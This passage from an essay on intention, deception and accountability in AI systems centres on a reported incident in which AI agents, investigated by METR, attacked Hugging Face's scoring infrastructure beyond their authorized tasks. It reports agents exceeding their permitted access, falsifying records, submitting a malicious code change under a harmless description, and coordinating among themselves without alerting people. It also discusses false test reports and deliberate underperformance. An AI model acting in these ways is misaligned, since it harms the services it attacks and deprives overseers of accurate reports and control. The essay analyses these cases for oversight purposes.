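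METR also had no access to the model behind the other 95 per cent, because OpenAI had deactivated it. With access, investigators could have tested the motive directly by returning the model to the point where an agent joined the attack, telling it how the scorer really worked, and seeing whether it still joined.

However, the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even while they were learning to falsify other parts of their records. Their reasoning is therefore probably more candid than that of a model trying to mislead its readers. On balance, METR's evidence supports its account of the whole attack fairly well, but is much weaker support for claims about any particular agent.

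### Whether to judge actions alone

Overseers could avoid these difficulties by ignoring intentions and judging only what a model does. Hugging Face had to shut the agents out regardless of what they wanted. Software that blocks access to a file works whether or not the model means well, and overseers can often check a log to see whether the model opened the file. Intentions can also be used to excuse bad behaviour. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. When METR asked the AI system for a second analysis of the episode, it suggested that the behaviour might be less worrying than it seemed because other agents had approved of it.

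The main reply is that deception and error can involve the same action. Suppose a model reports that all of a program's tests passed when two failed. If it misread the results, the developer can give it a clearer display. If it knew about the failures and wanted the user to believe otherwise, a clearer display won't help, and its other reports are suspect too. The two cases differ only in what the model believed and intended. Similarly, a model that deliberately does badly in an evaluation can give the same wrong answers as one that cannot do better.

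Someone who judges AI systems by their actions alone can argue that observing more actions will settle whether a model intends to mislead. Suppose a model makes ten false reports and all of them make its work look better. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, all ten would be flattering only once in 1,024 times. An observer who initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance of deception, with honest error as the only alternative, should now put it at 91 per cent. But training may also have given the model an optimistic habit without any intention to mislead. To distinguish the two, the observer could ask the model to look specifically for failures. A model that merely had the habit should usually report the failures it finds, whereas a deceptive one would have a reason to hide them.

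An interpretivist would say that intending to deceive consists in showing a pattern of this kind, while others would treat the pattern as evidence of an inner state. Overseers seldom need to settle which is right. They can decide whether to stop a model by looking at what it has done, and should not let a favourable account of its motives delay them. But they need some view of its beliefs and intentions to predict what else it will do and to decide how to correct it.

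The Hugging Face incident shows why the remedy depends on what the agents believed. If they had thought the attack was part of their exercises, clearer instructions might have prevented it. But they often wrote that it was not, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Instructions can still help in such cases, as the AI Security Institute's results with Astra suggest, but the developer also has to change how much weight the model gives them.

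### Holding a model to an instruction or a promise

A user who relies on a model's promise, or on its acceptance of an instruction, attributes to it an intention that will last until the time to act. The intention must also survive temptation, though Bratman allows that it may give way to a good reason. If a model agrees not to delete any files and then has no occasion to delete one, we learn little about its commitment. Better evidence would come from a task, given an hour later without a reminder, that the model could finish faster by deleting files.

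The agents in the Hugging Face incident kept some commitments to one another while ignoring the limits of their tasks. One agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of passing. It later tried to put the experiment off for two hours, until another agent pressed it to keep its word. It then reasoned that going ahead was fairer and apparently decided to do so, although METR could not confirm that it did. Another agent asked for consent to email the owner of a dataset and gave up the idea when one of the others objected.

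This resembles McGeer's account of how people make one another more predictable. Some of the agents could evidently keep to a commitment, or return to it, when others held them to it. Overseers had no comparable influence, partly because no person took part in the agents' discussions. METR found a few cases where an agent considered alerting people to what was going on, but the agent never did so.

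Holding someone accountable usually means expecting them to explain what they did, put it right if they can, and act differently in future. A model can do these things to some extent within a conversation, but it usually starts the next one with no memory of it. It could read the transcript and suggest why it acted as it did, but anyone else could do the same. Punishment would also make little sense. If the agent was the conversation, it no longer exists, and if it was something longer-lasting, retraining might improve its behaviour without it ever understanding what it did wrong.

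If a helpline adviser promises a caller a refund and then leaves the company, the caller expects the company to have recorded the promise and to pay, even if the next adviser knows nothing about it. An AI system without lasting commitments can be part of a similar arrangement if a person or company that remains in place is responsible for keeping its promises. The company may not have foreseen what its model would do, but it chose the model's permissions and how closely to monitor it.

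A model with a memory tool could do more to keep its own commitments by recording its promises and reading them at the start of each conversation. To check that the model isn't just obeying the latest text, a tester could have someone without authority tell it to ignore a recorded promise, and then have the person it made the promise to release it. A committed model should resist the instruction but accept the release. If the model would follow any note, even one a stranger had altered, users would have to rely on whoever controls the notes.
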